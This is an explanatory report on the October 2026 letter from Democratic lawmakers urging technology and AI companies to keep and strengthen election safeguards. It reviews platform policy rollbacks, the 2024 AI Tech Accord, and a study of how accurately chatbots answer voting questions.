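# The October 2026 warning by Democratic lawmakers to technology and AI companies about election safeguards

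## The October 2026 letter: who wrote it and what it asked

In October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, four senior Democrats in Congress wrote to the heads of technology companies about protecting the vote. The signers were Senators Alex Padilla of California and Mark Warner of Virginia, and Representatives Jim Himes of Connecticut and Joe Morelle of New York. They complained that the companies were doing less than they used to, and asked them to do more before the elections. The request covered social media companies and also AI developers, whose chatbots answer voters' questions and whose image, voice and video tools can imitate real people.

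The midterm elections on November 3, 2026, halfway through the president's term, determined control of Congress. All 435 House seats and 35 of the 100 Senate seats were on the ballot (MeriTalk, 2026), along with many state offices.

News of the letter came out on October 20, fourteen days before the vote. In *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported for the news site Nextgov that the lawmakers asked for stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. A safeguard here means any rule, product feature, staff team or test that a company uses to limit election-related harm from its service. "Backsliding" in the headline refers to the charge that companies now do less to protect elections than before.

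On October 21, Targeted News Service, which distributes official press releases, carried the one from Padilla's office. In its title, the four lawmakers demand that "Big Tech" uphold its election integrity efforts. Below the title is a line from their letter to the chief executives: "We strongly urge you to enhance--not reduce--your election security efforts". The lawmakers were referring to the final days before the midterms.

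That line contains two requests, and the second is harder to meet. To stop reducing its efforts, a company only has to leave its existing teams and rules in place until the election is over. To enhance them, it has about two weeks. That is too short to build and test a new system for detecting fake video, and anyone who wanted changes that large before November 3 needed to ask for them months earlier. A company can still put more reviewers on shift, place a link to the official election website above its search results or chatbot answers, and make sure that a county clerk with an urgent problem has a working phone number to call.

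The three subjects were the same for both kinds of company, but the companies control different things. A social media company decides what its feed recommends, which accounts it closes, which posts it labels and whose advertising it accepts. An AI developer never sees most of the places where a fake ends up, but it has earlier influence over what its model will generate and whether the resulting file carries a signal that software can detect. Meta and Google both run social media platforms and develop AI models.

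AI developers would have had a part in this even without fake videos, because voters also put questions to their chatbots. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that millions of Americans were using AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users said they searched for information with them.

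Social media companies also differ from one another. Corbeil and Ferentinos (2026), in *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms*, argue that the same misleading claim can behave very differently depending on where it appears. A video feed that runs on recommendations can show the claim to thousands of strangers. In a private messaging service, the claim passes between people who know each other, and the company may be unable to see it. A livestreaming service may let the person making the claim collect money during the broadcast. Corbeil and Ferentinos recommend that a company study how its own product spreads information before deciding what to prohibit. If they are right, the same request requires something different of each company, which makes it hard to judge afterwards which companies complied.

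### The signers

Each of the four was the most senior Democrat on a relevant committee. Because Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, that position was called ranking member for three of them. Warner's title was vice chairman, the Senate Intelligence Committee's name for much the same position.

Padilla served on the Senate Rules Committee and Morelle on the House Administration Committee. *Padilla, Morelle Demand DHS Restore Cybersecurity Funding*, from the Office of Senator Alex Padilla, described them as the top Democrats on the committees with jurisdiction over federal elections. Those committees would normally consider any bill to change how Americans elect Congress.

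Warner and Himes, the ranking member of the House Intelligence Committee, approached the subject differently, through their work overseeing the intelligence agencies. Their committees receive classified briefings, so they are among the few members who may learn of a foreign influence campaign before the public does. This gives their warning some weight but also makes it harder to check, since outsiders cannot tell how much of their concern rests on information they cannot publish.

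The signers had spent much of 2026 pressing the Trump administration on election security. On May 6, Warner wrote to Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has helped states secure elections. MeriTalk reported that state and local officials had told Warner CISA was no longer providing the election training, resources and information it had offered since its creation in 2018. Padilla and Warner then joined Senator Gary Peters of Michigan in a letter to administration officials, which Padilla's office announced in *Padilla, Warner, Peters Demand Answers on Election Security Preparations* (2026). The three senators complained of a lack of preparation, too little coordination with Congress and election officials, and unsupported public claims about weaknesses in voting systems.

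In September, Padilla and Morelle demanded that the Department of Homeland Security restore more than $39.6 million that Congress had directed to election security in an April spending bill, according to NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026). Part of the dispute concerned a centre through which election offices share warnings about threats. The two lawmakers wrote that "time is running out" to help those offices defend against cyberattacks and false information.

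Those letters help explain the October one. If the federal government does less for election offices, more depends on the states and on the companies whose services carry the false claims. Among the October signers, Warner (2026) had already written to the AI developer Anthropic in March, and Morelle had signed an August letter to Meta.

No Republican signed the October letter, although an earlier letter to seven AI companies about election information had support from both parties. By then, each side in the campaign was using the phrase "election security" against the other. After President Trump addressed the nation, Morelle issued a statement through his congressional office accusing him of reviving old lies "as a pretext to undermine the results in November". In the week of the letter, News From The States reported in *Dems in Congress say they're wary Trump won't accept results of election*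 (2026) that the top Democrats on the intelligence committees were preparing for Trump to allege foreign interference to discredit results he disliked. They wanted to be able to reach senior intelligence officials immediately if he did.

Warner and Himes wanted companies to find real foreign campaigns, but they also feared false or exaggerated claims of such campaigns. These two concerns conflict somewhat, because a company that announces a real discovery in the last week of October may help people who want to cast doubt on the vote count if it is careless about the scale of what it found.

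### How the United States runs its elections

States, not the federal government, run American elections. The Constitution leaves the management of congressional elections to the states and lets Congress make rules for them, but a president has no authority to overhaul state election law, according to *Trump's actions could affect the 2026 midterm elections* (Sherman, 2025), written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In most states a secretary of state oversees the process, while county or town officials keep the voter rolls, assign polling places, send out ballots and count them. *2026 Election Threats*, by the Leadership Now Project, advises business leaders who want to support fair elections to contact the secretary of state's office or the county elections clerk.

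As a result, many of a voter's questions have no single national answer. Some states let people register on Election Day, while others close registration weeks before. Rules on identification, postal ballots and early voting also differ, and a voter's polling place can depend on which side of a street they live on. Because a statement correct in one county may be false in the next, people can spread false voting information without meaning to, and a company with one product for the whole country will struggle to catch it.

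Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), a June letter from a group of civil society organisations to technology executives, described "rampant confusion" about where and how to cast a ballot, and blamed changes in election law and the widespread redrawing of districts. Someone who had voted at the same school for ten years could have a new district and new candidates, and good reason to check where and how to vote.

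The vote count is more secure than this might suggest. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described election procedures as bipartisan by design, open to view at critical points, and protected by several layers of redundancy and verification. It held that this foundation had not changed even as federal support declined. Social media posts can influence whether people vote and for whom, and can persuade them afterwards that the count was rigged, but they cannot alter ballots already cast.

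The last two weeks before the election matter because corrections take time. A voter who reads the wrong registration deadline in August has a fair chance of finding out, but one who hears falsely on the last afternoon that her polling place has closed has only a few hours, and the local office that could correct the error is busy running the election. Early voting lengthens the period of risk, and in many states people were already casting ballots when the four Democrats wrote. The risk also continues after the polls close. The Leadership Now Project warned that in a close election, disputes over certification (the official confirmation of results) in even a few districts could delay the seating of members when the new Congress met on January 3, 2027.

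### Three kinds of harm

The harms DiMolfetta listed overlap, but each has a different test. The test for false voting information is whether a statement is wrong about how, when, where or whether a person can vote, regardless of who made it or why. A chatbot that gives a voter the previous election's registration deadline has produced false voting information, even though nobody intended harm.

A foreign influence campaign is a coordinated effort by a foreign state or its agents to sway opinion while hiding their role. It is defined by who is behind it, so the posts may be opinion or even true. In October 2024, a video spread online that seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. Federal agencies soon announced that Russian actors had made it. The video was presumably meant to make Americans distrust the count and each other. It did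 not misstate when or where to vote.

Deceptive AI content means images, audio, video or text that someone has made or altered with AI so that people take it for something it is not. A deepfake is deceptive AI content that imitates a real person. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them to skip the state's primary and save their vote for November. The calls arguably also gave false voting information, because people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. An American political consultant had commissioned the clone. Warner cited the calls, along with Russia's efforts in 2024, when he wrote to Anthropic.

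One post can be all three. For example, a foreign intelligence service could run an account that poses as a local television station and, the day before the election, post an AI-made video of the county clerk announcing that a burst pipe has moved voting to Thursday. The post would give a false voting date, hide its foreign source, and show the clerk saying something she never said.

There are several ways to catch this post. The county office knows when the election is. An investigator at the social media company might notice that the account posts in step with forty others, all of them a month old. Software might find a signal that the AI developer's video tool left in the file. But if the intelligence service hires an actress to play the clerk, the software finds nothing and the video does the same damage. If a local prankster posts it alone, the investigator has no network to trace, and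 the voter still turns up on Thursday. A company can be good at one of these methods and poor at the others, so a general promise to "protect elections" is of little use until the company ties it to a particular harm.

### What would make the warning right

Testing the charge of backsliding requires knowing what the companies once did and what they had promised, for instance in the voluntary pledge on deceptive AI election content that many of them signed in Munich in February 2024. Even then the charge can be disputed, because a company may drop one safeguard and add another. Meta replaced its fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections and a note appears only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. In the August letter that Morelle signed, published by the Office of Congressman Kevin Mullin, House members asked Meta how the notes compared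 with the amount of misinformation that the old programme had flagged. Without an answer, readers can't tell whether the change left voters worse off.

How much criticism a company deserves also depends on whether the safeguards work. If a label makes no difference to what people believe, a company that removes it has broken a promise and perhaps done little else wrong. But if a link to the county's website keeps people from missing the election, a company that never offered one deserves more criticism than one that cut back on labels.

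In October, the four lawmakers could only urge the companies to adopt these measures. A ranking member cannot issue a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony, alone. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that, after the midterms, Democrats were due to take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, which would give them the subpoena power.

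## What the companies had promised and which safeguards were cut

Without subpoenas, the four lawmakers had to base their charge of backsliding on what companies chose to publish and what reporters, researchers and earlier congressional inquiries had found. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, kept at the University of Pittsburgh, is a useful timeline of policy changes at Facebook, X, YouTube, TikTok and two smaller services. In *Tracking Social Media Platforms’ Fluctuating Approaches to US Elections*, Silva and Schwanke (2024) explain how they built it and warn that most entries come from the companies and so reflect the image they want to convey. They also left out research that found a company failing to apply its own rules. The tracker is therefore better evidence that a company announced a change than that it carried it out.

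"Safeguards" can mean written rules, staff, enforcement, fact-checking, researchers' access to data or public reporting. An auditor would also need to compare each of these separately against a starting year, because a company can cut one and keep another. It could keep a rule but dismiss the staff who enforce it, or enforce the rule well but close the data tool that let outsiders check its enforcement.

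### Which year to compare with

The companies tried hardest to protect the election in 2020. Facebook added links to credible sources to posts about voting, blocked new political ads in the last week of the campaign, and stopped all political ads for a week after the election. Twitter (now X) corrected false claims about postal voting in advance and limited the spread of tweets it had labelled misleading. In December YouTube began removing videos containing claims that fraud had decided the presidential election.

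Silva and Schwanke count these among the platforms' most proactive efforts, but also record that false stories about a stolen election spread widely there. A company that does less than it did in 2020 has therefore not necessarily dropped measures that worked. Some of that year's measures were also contentious. In October 2020, Facebook and Twitter both limited the circulation of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. A return to the 2020 safeguards would presumably not include that kind of restriction.

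The platforms' stated election policies had changed little by the 2022 midterms. Columbia Journalism Review's *The platforms and the challenges of the next election* summed up the plans of Meta, Twitter, Google and TikTok as "stay the course". Twitter was a partial exception, since in January 2022 it had stopped removing claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Its retreat had therefore begun at least nine months before Elon Musk bought the company.

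The large cuts came in 2023, so comparing later safeguards with those of 2024 sets a low standard. Before the 2024 election, the advocacy group Accountable Tech scored ten platforms on their preparations and found that only TikTok and Snapchat had policies against deceptively manipulated media of public figures. Nextdoor, the neighbourhood network, scored lowest, at 17 percent.

The choice of baseline year skews the ranking of companies. X looks fairly steady when compared with 2024 because it had made its deepest known cuts by the end of 2023. Meta looks worst by that comparison, since it kept its fact-checkers through the 2024 election and dropped them two months later.

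Social media companies' current safeguards are probably best compared with those they had in 2022, which was also a midterm year and came before most of the layoffs. For AI developers, 2024 is the only sensible comparison, because ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot, came out three weeks after the 2022 vote.

Meta's record on election safeguards varies considerably by year. The table draws on Pitt Cyber's entries, Silva and Schwanke's history, and the election plan that Meta (2026) published in February and updated in June. CrowdTangle was a tool that let researchers and journalists follow how posts spread on Meta's services.

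| Safeguard at Meta | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against false voting information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block on new political ads in the final week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside fact-checking in the US | Yes | Yes | Yes, weakened | No |
| CrowdTangle | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Labels on AI-made posts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Community Notes | No | No | No | Yes |

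Against 2022, Meta has lost two safeguards in the table and gained two. Most of the argument has been about fact-checking and its replacement.

### Meta's end to fact-checking in the United States

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its programme with independent fact-checkers, starting in the United States, according to PBS NewsHour's *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). PolitiFact's *Meta ending third party fact checking partnership* describes how the programme worked. Meta gathered posts on a subject such as an election, and the fact-checking organisations chose which claims to examine by their own editorial standards. They consulted primary sources and public data, interviewed people, and then rated the claim. When they rated a post false or misleading, Meta, which decided the penalties, showed it to fewer people and notified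 those who had shared it or were about to.

Meta had already loosened its fact-checking programme. In September 2023 it let users opt out, and in August 2024 it stopped temporarily demoting posts that were awaiting a check. Because a proper check takes time, a false post can now spread without being demoted until the check is finished.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a video explaining the decision that the system had come to produce "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*, Semafor). Joel Kaplan, the company's new head of global policy, spoke of undoing "mission creep" that had made its rules too restrictive, according to Christian Daily's *Meta to remove 'biased' fact-checking with new user-based moderation system*. The company also said that expert fact-checkers had "their own biases" and had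 ended up checking too much, the Milwaukee Independent reported.

The complaint about mistakes deserves some weight, because a wrong rating reduced the speaker's audience. Zuckerberg also admitted that the change would probably let more "bad stuff" through.

The complaint about bias is harder to test. OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025) cites research that Republicans circulated more unfounded claims. If so, even a fair fact-checker would flag more Republican posts, so counting flags by party can't show whether fact-checkers were biased. But OPB notes that researchers lack the data to establish bias across a whole platform. Meta had closed CrowdTangle five months earlier, although that tool alone could not have provided enough evidence.

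Many people suspected a political motive. When reporters asked Donald Trump, then president-elect, whether Zuckerberg was responding to threats Trump had made against him, Trump said "Probably," according to OPB. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, welcomed the news as an admission of censorship. Neither reaction shows whether the new system works worse than the old one.

The decision left Meta's rule against false voting information in place. States United's *Social Media Policies*, a compilation of platform rules, lists Meta's ban on posts with false or misleading information about election dates, locations, times or eligibility. In its 2026 plan, Meta still promises to enforce its policies against inaccurate information on when, where and how to vote. Meta's staff and software can apply that rule without a fact-checker's rating.

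Meta dropped a check on claims that the rule does not cover, such as claims that voting machines switched votes or that a candidate said something she never said.

Meta's 2026 plan also keeps some older safeguards. Political advertisers must still get authorisation and state who paid for their ads, which Meta keeps in a public library for seven years. State and local officials can still send voting alerts to Facebook users in their area, and have sent more than a billion. Meta also requires people to disclose realistic video or audio that they have digitally created or altered. In June it announced a tool that will tell users when it detects that an ad was made with another company's AI.

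Meta writes in its plan that it "continues" to run its Election Operations Center, where staff from several teams watch for abuse in real time. But in September 2024 the New York Times reported, in an article listed in Pitt Cyber's tracker, that Meta had no "war room" for that year's election. The two accounts may describe different things, or the same thing at very different sizes. Outsiders cannot tell which from the plan alone, because they would need to know how many people work in the centre and for how many hours a day.

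### How Community Notes selects a note

Volunteers now do the work that fact-checkers used to do for Meta. According to Meta, a contributor writes a note on a public post that seems misleading or confusing, and the note stays hidden until raters who usually disagree with each other approve it. Contributors must be over 18 and in the United States, with an account in good standing that is more than six months old and has a verified phone number or two-factor login. They can write notes on posts by politicians and by Meta's own executives.

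A majority of contributors can favour a note without the opposing camps agreeing on it. Suppose eighty contributors rate a note on a post about rigged voting machines, and seventy find it helpful. If nearly all of those seventy have sided with one another on earlier notes, the note stays hidden. A note with only twenty favourable ratings could appear if they came from both camps.

The requirement stops one party's supporters from voting their own corrections onto the other party's posts. It also makes notes hardest to publish on the most divisive claims, which in an election include claims of fraud. A false report about a polling place in a small county is hard to correct because hardly any contributors know the right answer. Each step also takes time, so a note may appear too late to help a voter on Election Day.

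A published note also seems to do less than a fact-check did. Under the old programme, Meta reduced the reach of false posts, but its 2026 plan describes notes as added context and mentions no reduction in reach.

Critics take their evidence from X, where the system has run longest. Twitter launched it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. In their June 2026 letter to technology executives, Verified Voting and other civil society groups argued that crowd-sourced tools had failed to keep up with the volume of election falsehoods in 2024. They cited a report on X's notes by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of the platforms. They also cited an MIT Sloan School of Management article to argue that fact-checking works better than notes alone.

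Meta said it had seen the approach work on X, and argues that requiring agreement between people with different views reduces bias and improves the notes that appear. In *Beyond Election Day*, a newsletter otherwise scathing about X, newpublic called the notes an important experiment in labelling false information, though nowhere near enough to offset the platform's other changes.

Meta's argument is about the notes that readers see, while its critics are concerned with the false posts that never get one. Both could be right, because notes could be accurate and fair but appear on too few posts, and too late. Comparing the notes with the old fact-checking programme would require knowing what share of false election posts on Facebook each one visibly flagged, and after how many hours. Without those figures, the claim that Meta replaced a working safeguard with a weaker one is plausible, mainly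 because flagged posts no longer have their reach reduced, but it is unproven.

Meta could have kept its fact-checkers in the United States alongside Community Notes, an option implied by the word "alone" in the civil society letter. Running both would have let Meta measure which caught more.

### X, YouTube and TikTok

The charge of backsliding is strongest against X, if the comparison starts in 2020 or 2022. Pitt Cyber lists a 15 percent cut to Twitter's trust and safety team, the people who write and enforce its content rules, days before the 2022 midterms. In April 2023 the company removed its labels from state-controlled media. That September it cut half of its election integrity team, including the leadership. According to newpublic, the company lost 43 percent of all its trust and safety jobs. X also reversed its ban on political ads, with what Silva and Schwanke describe as an opaque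 certification process. It moved from removing posts that broke its rules towards making them less visible.

X kept some safeguards. It updated its civic integrity policy in 2023, the same month it halved the team, and later extended Community Notes to images. In July 2024 it suspended nearly 1,000 fake Russian accounts. But in October 2024 Musk, who had endorsed Trump, set up an "Election Integrity Community" on the platform, where false claims of voter fraud spread. That makes X's rule against misleading people about elections hard to take at face value.

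In its clearest reversal, YouTube said on June 2, 2023, that it would stop removing videos with false claims about the 2020 presidential election (Wenn, 2023, *How Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube plan to address 2024 election misinformation*, PolitiFact). In September 2025 it went further and created a way for creators banned under its former rules on elections and COVID-19 to return. By then, a Senate committee's letter had revealed that layoffs left YouTube with a single policy lead for misinformation worldwide.

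It is debatable whether the June 2023 decision harms anyone in 2026. A video claiming that the 2020 election was stolen does not send voters to the wrong polling place, and a company can reasonably doubt that it should police a political dispute forever. But people who have watched such videos for years may be more likely to believe that the next election was stolen too.

YouTube and its parent, Google, also added safeguards. In late 2023, Google began requiring political advertisers to disclose AI-made content, and a month before the 2024 election YouTube announced panels with information on voting, candidates and results.

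Wenn compared the written policies of all four large platforms in mid-2023 and found that most had not changed since the 2022 midterms and that enforcement was inconsistent. Many of the layoffs had already happened by then, so companies that had just let go of many of the people who applied the rules would still have passed an audit of the published rules alone.

The charge of cutting safeguards fits TikTok least well. It formed partnerships with fact-checkers for the 2020 election and continued to ban political ads in 2024, although paid influencers could get around the ban. It introduced a label for AI-made content in 2023 and announced new controls over such content in November 2025. In April 2025 it also announced Footnotes, its own version of user-written corrections. Footnotes would count as a cut only if it had replaced TikTok's fact-checkers, and Pitt Cyber's entries, which run to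 November 2025, don't record that happening. TikTok did reduce trust and safety jobs, according to newpublic, but it is unknown how many of those jobs concerned American elections.

Isabel Linzer and Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, published *Countdown to the Midterms* in February 2026. It found "consequential changes" to content moderation that would influence what people saw before the 2026 elections, as quoted in Just Security's *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do*. Just Security lists large reductions in trust and safety work at the major platforms among these changes. A journal article by Katzenbach, Kuznetsova and Dubois also finds that many platforms have scaled back some of their election commitments, according to ZeMKI's summary, *New publication on election related policies of social media platforms* (2026).

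### The 2024 Tech Accord and the AI developers

AI developers have a much shorter record, and their main promise is the 2024 Tech Accord. Twenty companies had signed it when it was announced in Munich on February 16, 2024, and the number later grew to 27. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, TikTok and X.

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and election officials, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover written text, such as a chatbot answer that gives the wrong registration deadline. It also exempts models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

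The signers made eight commitments:

1. develop technology to limit the risks, such as watermarks and provenance data;
2. assess their models for ways people might misuse them;
3. seek to detect deceptive AI content on their platforms;
4. seek to deal with it appropriately, with regard for satire and political expression;
5. share good practice and tools with one another;
6. tell the public what they are doing;
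7. keep consulting civil society groups and academics;
8. support public education about the problem.

The accord's wording makes a breach almost impossible to prove, because a company that "seeks to" detect fakes has kept its promise even if it finds none. PBS NewsHour's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) highlighted the phrase "reasonable precautions", which is similarly vague. The companies also committed themselves only "through 2024".

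In May 2024, when Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, he sent each signer of the accord nine questions about what it was actually doing and wrote that the accord's impact would depend on the "efficacy – and durability" of the measures, according to Falls Church News-Press' *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments* (2024).

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the best available audit, uses these answers. It covers three occasions on which signers could report progress: Warner's letter, an update on the accord's website, and a request from the Brennan Center itself in December 2024. It takes every statement at face value and scores it against the eight commitments.

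About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half used the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across these three occasions, the companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times, but Meta and X did not.

The answers varied in quality as much as in number. Google gave Warner details, including a contribution of 25 million euros to a fund for fact-checkers. X told him that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not name a mechanism. Because the accord set no common measures and gave outsiders no right to inspect anything, the Brennan Center could grade only what companies wrote. A company with a low score might have done little, or it might have done a good deal without reporting it.

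The commitments lasted only through December 2024, so a company that stopped an accord practice in 2025 broke no promise. It may still have been "backsliding" in the sense of doing less. But Pitt Cyber's tracker covers social media services, and no similar timeline of dated cuts supports the charge against OpenAI, Anthropic or the makers of image and voice tools. The case against them in 2026 is mostly that their products had become far more capable while the one joint pledge had lapsed.

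### What Warner and civil society groups asked for in 2026

Warner sent his letter of March 16, 2026, to 17 companies, including Anthropic. A week earlier, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and of a Senate candidate. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) reproduces the letter. In it, Warner named the accord among "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms, though the accord's commitments had expired more than a year before he wrote.

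Nine of the 17 recipients had signed the accord. The other eight (xAI, Cohere, Midjourney, Canva, Synthesia, Bluesky, Pinterest and Reddit) do not appear on the list of signers Warner wrote to in 2024, so he was asking them to make new commitments. X had signed the accord but was not a named recipient this time, though Musk's AI company xAI was.

Warner made six requests of companies that sell AI models and editing software:

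- attach provenance data and visible watermarks to whatever people make with the product;
- require the same, through licence terms, of firms that resell it;
- share detection methods with platforms, rival developers and trustworthy news organisations;
- staff a rapid channel through which journalists and civil society groups can have a suspect file checked;
- give victims of impersonation a way to report it;
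- look for impersonation campaigns proactively and warn the victims.

The platforms received ten requests. Several mirror those made to developers, asking platforms to screen uploads for the signals that developers attach, build or buy detectors for files that carry none, and take reports from victims. Warner also wanted clear terms of service on manipulated media, help for candidates and election officials in authenticating their own posts, and a public database of the fakes that a platform had found in breach of its rules. Of these requests, the database would help an outside auditor most, because it would show what a company had caught and, by omission, what it had missed.

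All sixteen requests concern manipulated media. None covers restoring staff or fact-checkers, or handling text posts that give a false polling date. The October letter, which addressed false voting information and foreign influence campaigns, was broader, as was the civil society letter of June 17.

The 24 organisations behind that second letter, including Verified Voting, wanted companies to label AI-made content, restrict election-related uses of AI tools, and give users an easy way to report false information. They also asked companies to help with cybersecurity, publish reports before and after the election, and recommit to the accord. They wanted platforms to return to professional fact-checking and to adopt stricter procedures from 90 days before the vote until officials certified the results. Ninety days before November 3 was August 5, so companies had seven weeks to prepare, compared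 with two after the October letter.

The groups wrote that several platforms had rolled back election programmes "over the past year and a half". That puts their baseline at about the end of 2024, the least favourable starting point for Meta and the most favourable for X. They conceded that some companies might already have policies that met many of the requests, but said policies were not enough without enforcement.

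### The figures that only the companies have

Little public information is available about enforcement. In an August 17 letter, Representative Kevin Mullin, whose California district includes Meta's headquarters, and 18 other House Democrats asked Zuckerberg nine detailed questions. They called Meta's approach to 2026 "inadequate", according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026). They objected to the end of fact-checking, to reports that Meta had handed more of its privacy and integrity reviews to AI systems with less human oversight, and to the amount of AI-made content on its services.

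The lawmakers had recent cases to point to. A 22-year-old medical student in India had used AI to invent "Emily Hart", a conservative American influencer. Instagram eventually removed the account for fraudulent activity, but only after "Hart" had gathered thousands of subscribers. The letter's signers said that in the month before they wrote, Meta had launched and then withdrawn a tool that made deepfakes of users without their consent. Moderators would not normally be the people to stop such a tool, because Meta had built it itself.

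The first question asked how Meta's staff and budget for elections in 2026 compared with 2020 and 2024. Public information is too limited to answer it. According to Pitt Cyber's tracker, a Senate committee reported in 2023 that Meta had laid off 80 percent of the staff who worked on election issues, but Meta may have since rehired or moved the work to other teams. Meta says it has spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the last decade, but that figure covers everything from scams to account security, so election spending could have fallen or risen steeply since 2020.

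The House members also asked how much content Meta had removed for breaking its rules since January 2025, compared with 2023 and 2024. A drop in removals could mean that Meta enforced its rules less, that it narrowed them, or that people broke them less often. An independent check of a random sample of posts would be more informative than the total, but outsiders can't draw that sample without access to the data.

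The lawmakers also asked Meta whether state and local election officials had a dedicated way to report misleading voting information, who staffed it, and how long the company had taken on average to respond in 2025 and 2026. The answers would be easier to judge because response times can be compared with polling hours, which typically last about twelve hours. If a response takes a day, a clerk who reports a false claim on election morning that a polling place has closed will hear back after voting has ended.

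## Giving voters correct answers about how, when and where to vote

County clerks can report false posts, but they can't see what a chatbot tells a voter in a private conversation, and neither can fact-checkers or Community Notes contributors. But anyone can ask the same chatbot the same question and compare its answer with state law, so outsiders can judge this safeguard more easily than most of what the platforms do.

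Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys showing that 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. AI answers also reach people who don't use chatbots. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, 60 percent of American adults say they read the AI summaries that appear above their search results.

### From the question to the answer

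*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six AI models in June 2026 with questions about voting in ten states. It was written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism. One Ohio question was whether a voter who has missed the deadline for changing her address can still vote. Each model answered once in English and once in Spanish, and seven of the twelve answers were outdated or wrong.

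Companies attach official data and banners only to questions that their software recognises as being about elections. That is easy with "How do I register to vote in Ohio?" but harder with "I moved in September and forgot to update my address, am I stuck?", which could just as well be about a driving licence. The second question also leaves out the state, so a chatbot that guesses wrong can give someone in Ohio an accurate account of Pennsylvania's rules. States United warns about wrong-state answers, but nearly all of its test questions named the state, and de la Fuente and colleagues set the location of their queries to the right one. Neither test shows how often chatbots give rules for the wrong state when the user doesn't name one.

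Next, the chatbot either searches the web or answers from its training data, the text the model learned from. That text ends at some date, so without a search the model has no information about later laws or court rulings. De la Fuente and colleagues turned on web search for every model, but the models did not always use it. Some answers cited no source, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of these answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. DeepSeek's model gave 2024 election dates 15 times and placed the election in 2025 in 36 answers.

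A search helps only if it finds current pages. In 2026, Arizona voters had five calendar days after the election, until Sunday, November 8, to confirm a signature that officials could not match. Five of the six models gave an older limit of five business days, so a voter who relied on them could have come in on Tuesday, November 10, two days too late. In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling established that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope could not by itself disqualify a postal ballot. All six models missed this ruling in at least one of the two languages.

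No model got more than 70 percent of the Arizona answers right, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart, which suggests to de la Fuente and colleagues that up-to-date information was hard to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30 to 83 percent. Some models evidently handled Ohio's rules, so the developers of the others could probably fix much of the problem themselves. For Arizona, developers may need help from election officials. The researchers advise officials to remove old pages and outdated PDFs from their websites.

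Even when a chatbot has the right page, it can leave out an important exception. Utah asks voters to write four digits from an identity document on their postal ballot, but in 2026 officials could count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. This is a problem because voters can ask about the rule directly only if they already know it exists.

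Some answers were false. Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave Election Day as November 4, a day late. Several answers suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. On the Ohio question, models sent voters to the wrong polling place and overstated what happens to a provisional ballot cast at the wrong location. Officials set provisional ballots aside until they have confirmed the voter is eligible.

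### How often the answers are wrong

De la Fuente and colleagues asked 15 ordinary voting questions for each state, for a total of 150 answers per model in each language. They first wrote full answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible problems, and seven analysts scored each response as accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated, or inaccurate. "Incomplete" meant the core answer was right but a voter following it could still fail, for instance by missing a deadline.

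In English, 71 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, 16 percent incomplete, 6 percent outdated and 6 percent inaccurate. Every model did worse in Spanish, mostly because its answers left more out.

| Model and developer | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | no more than 64% |
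| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

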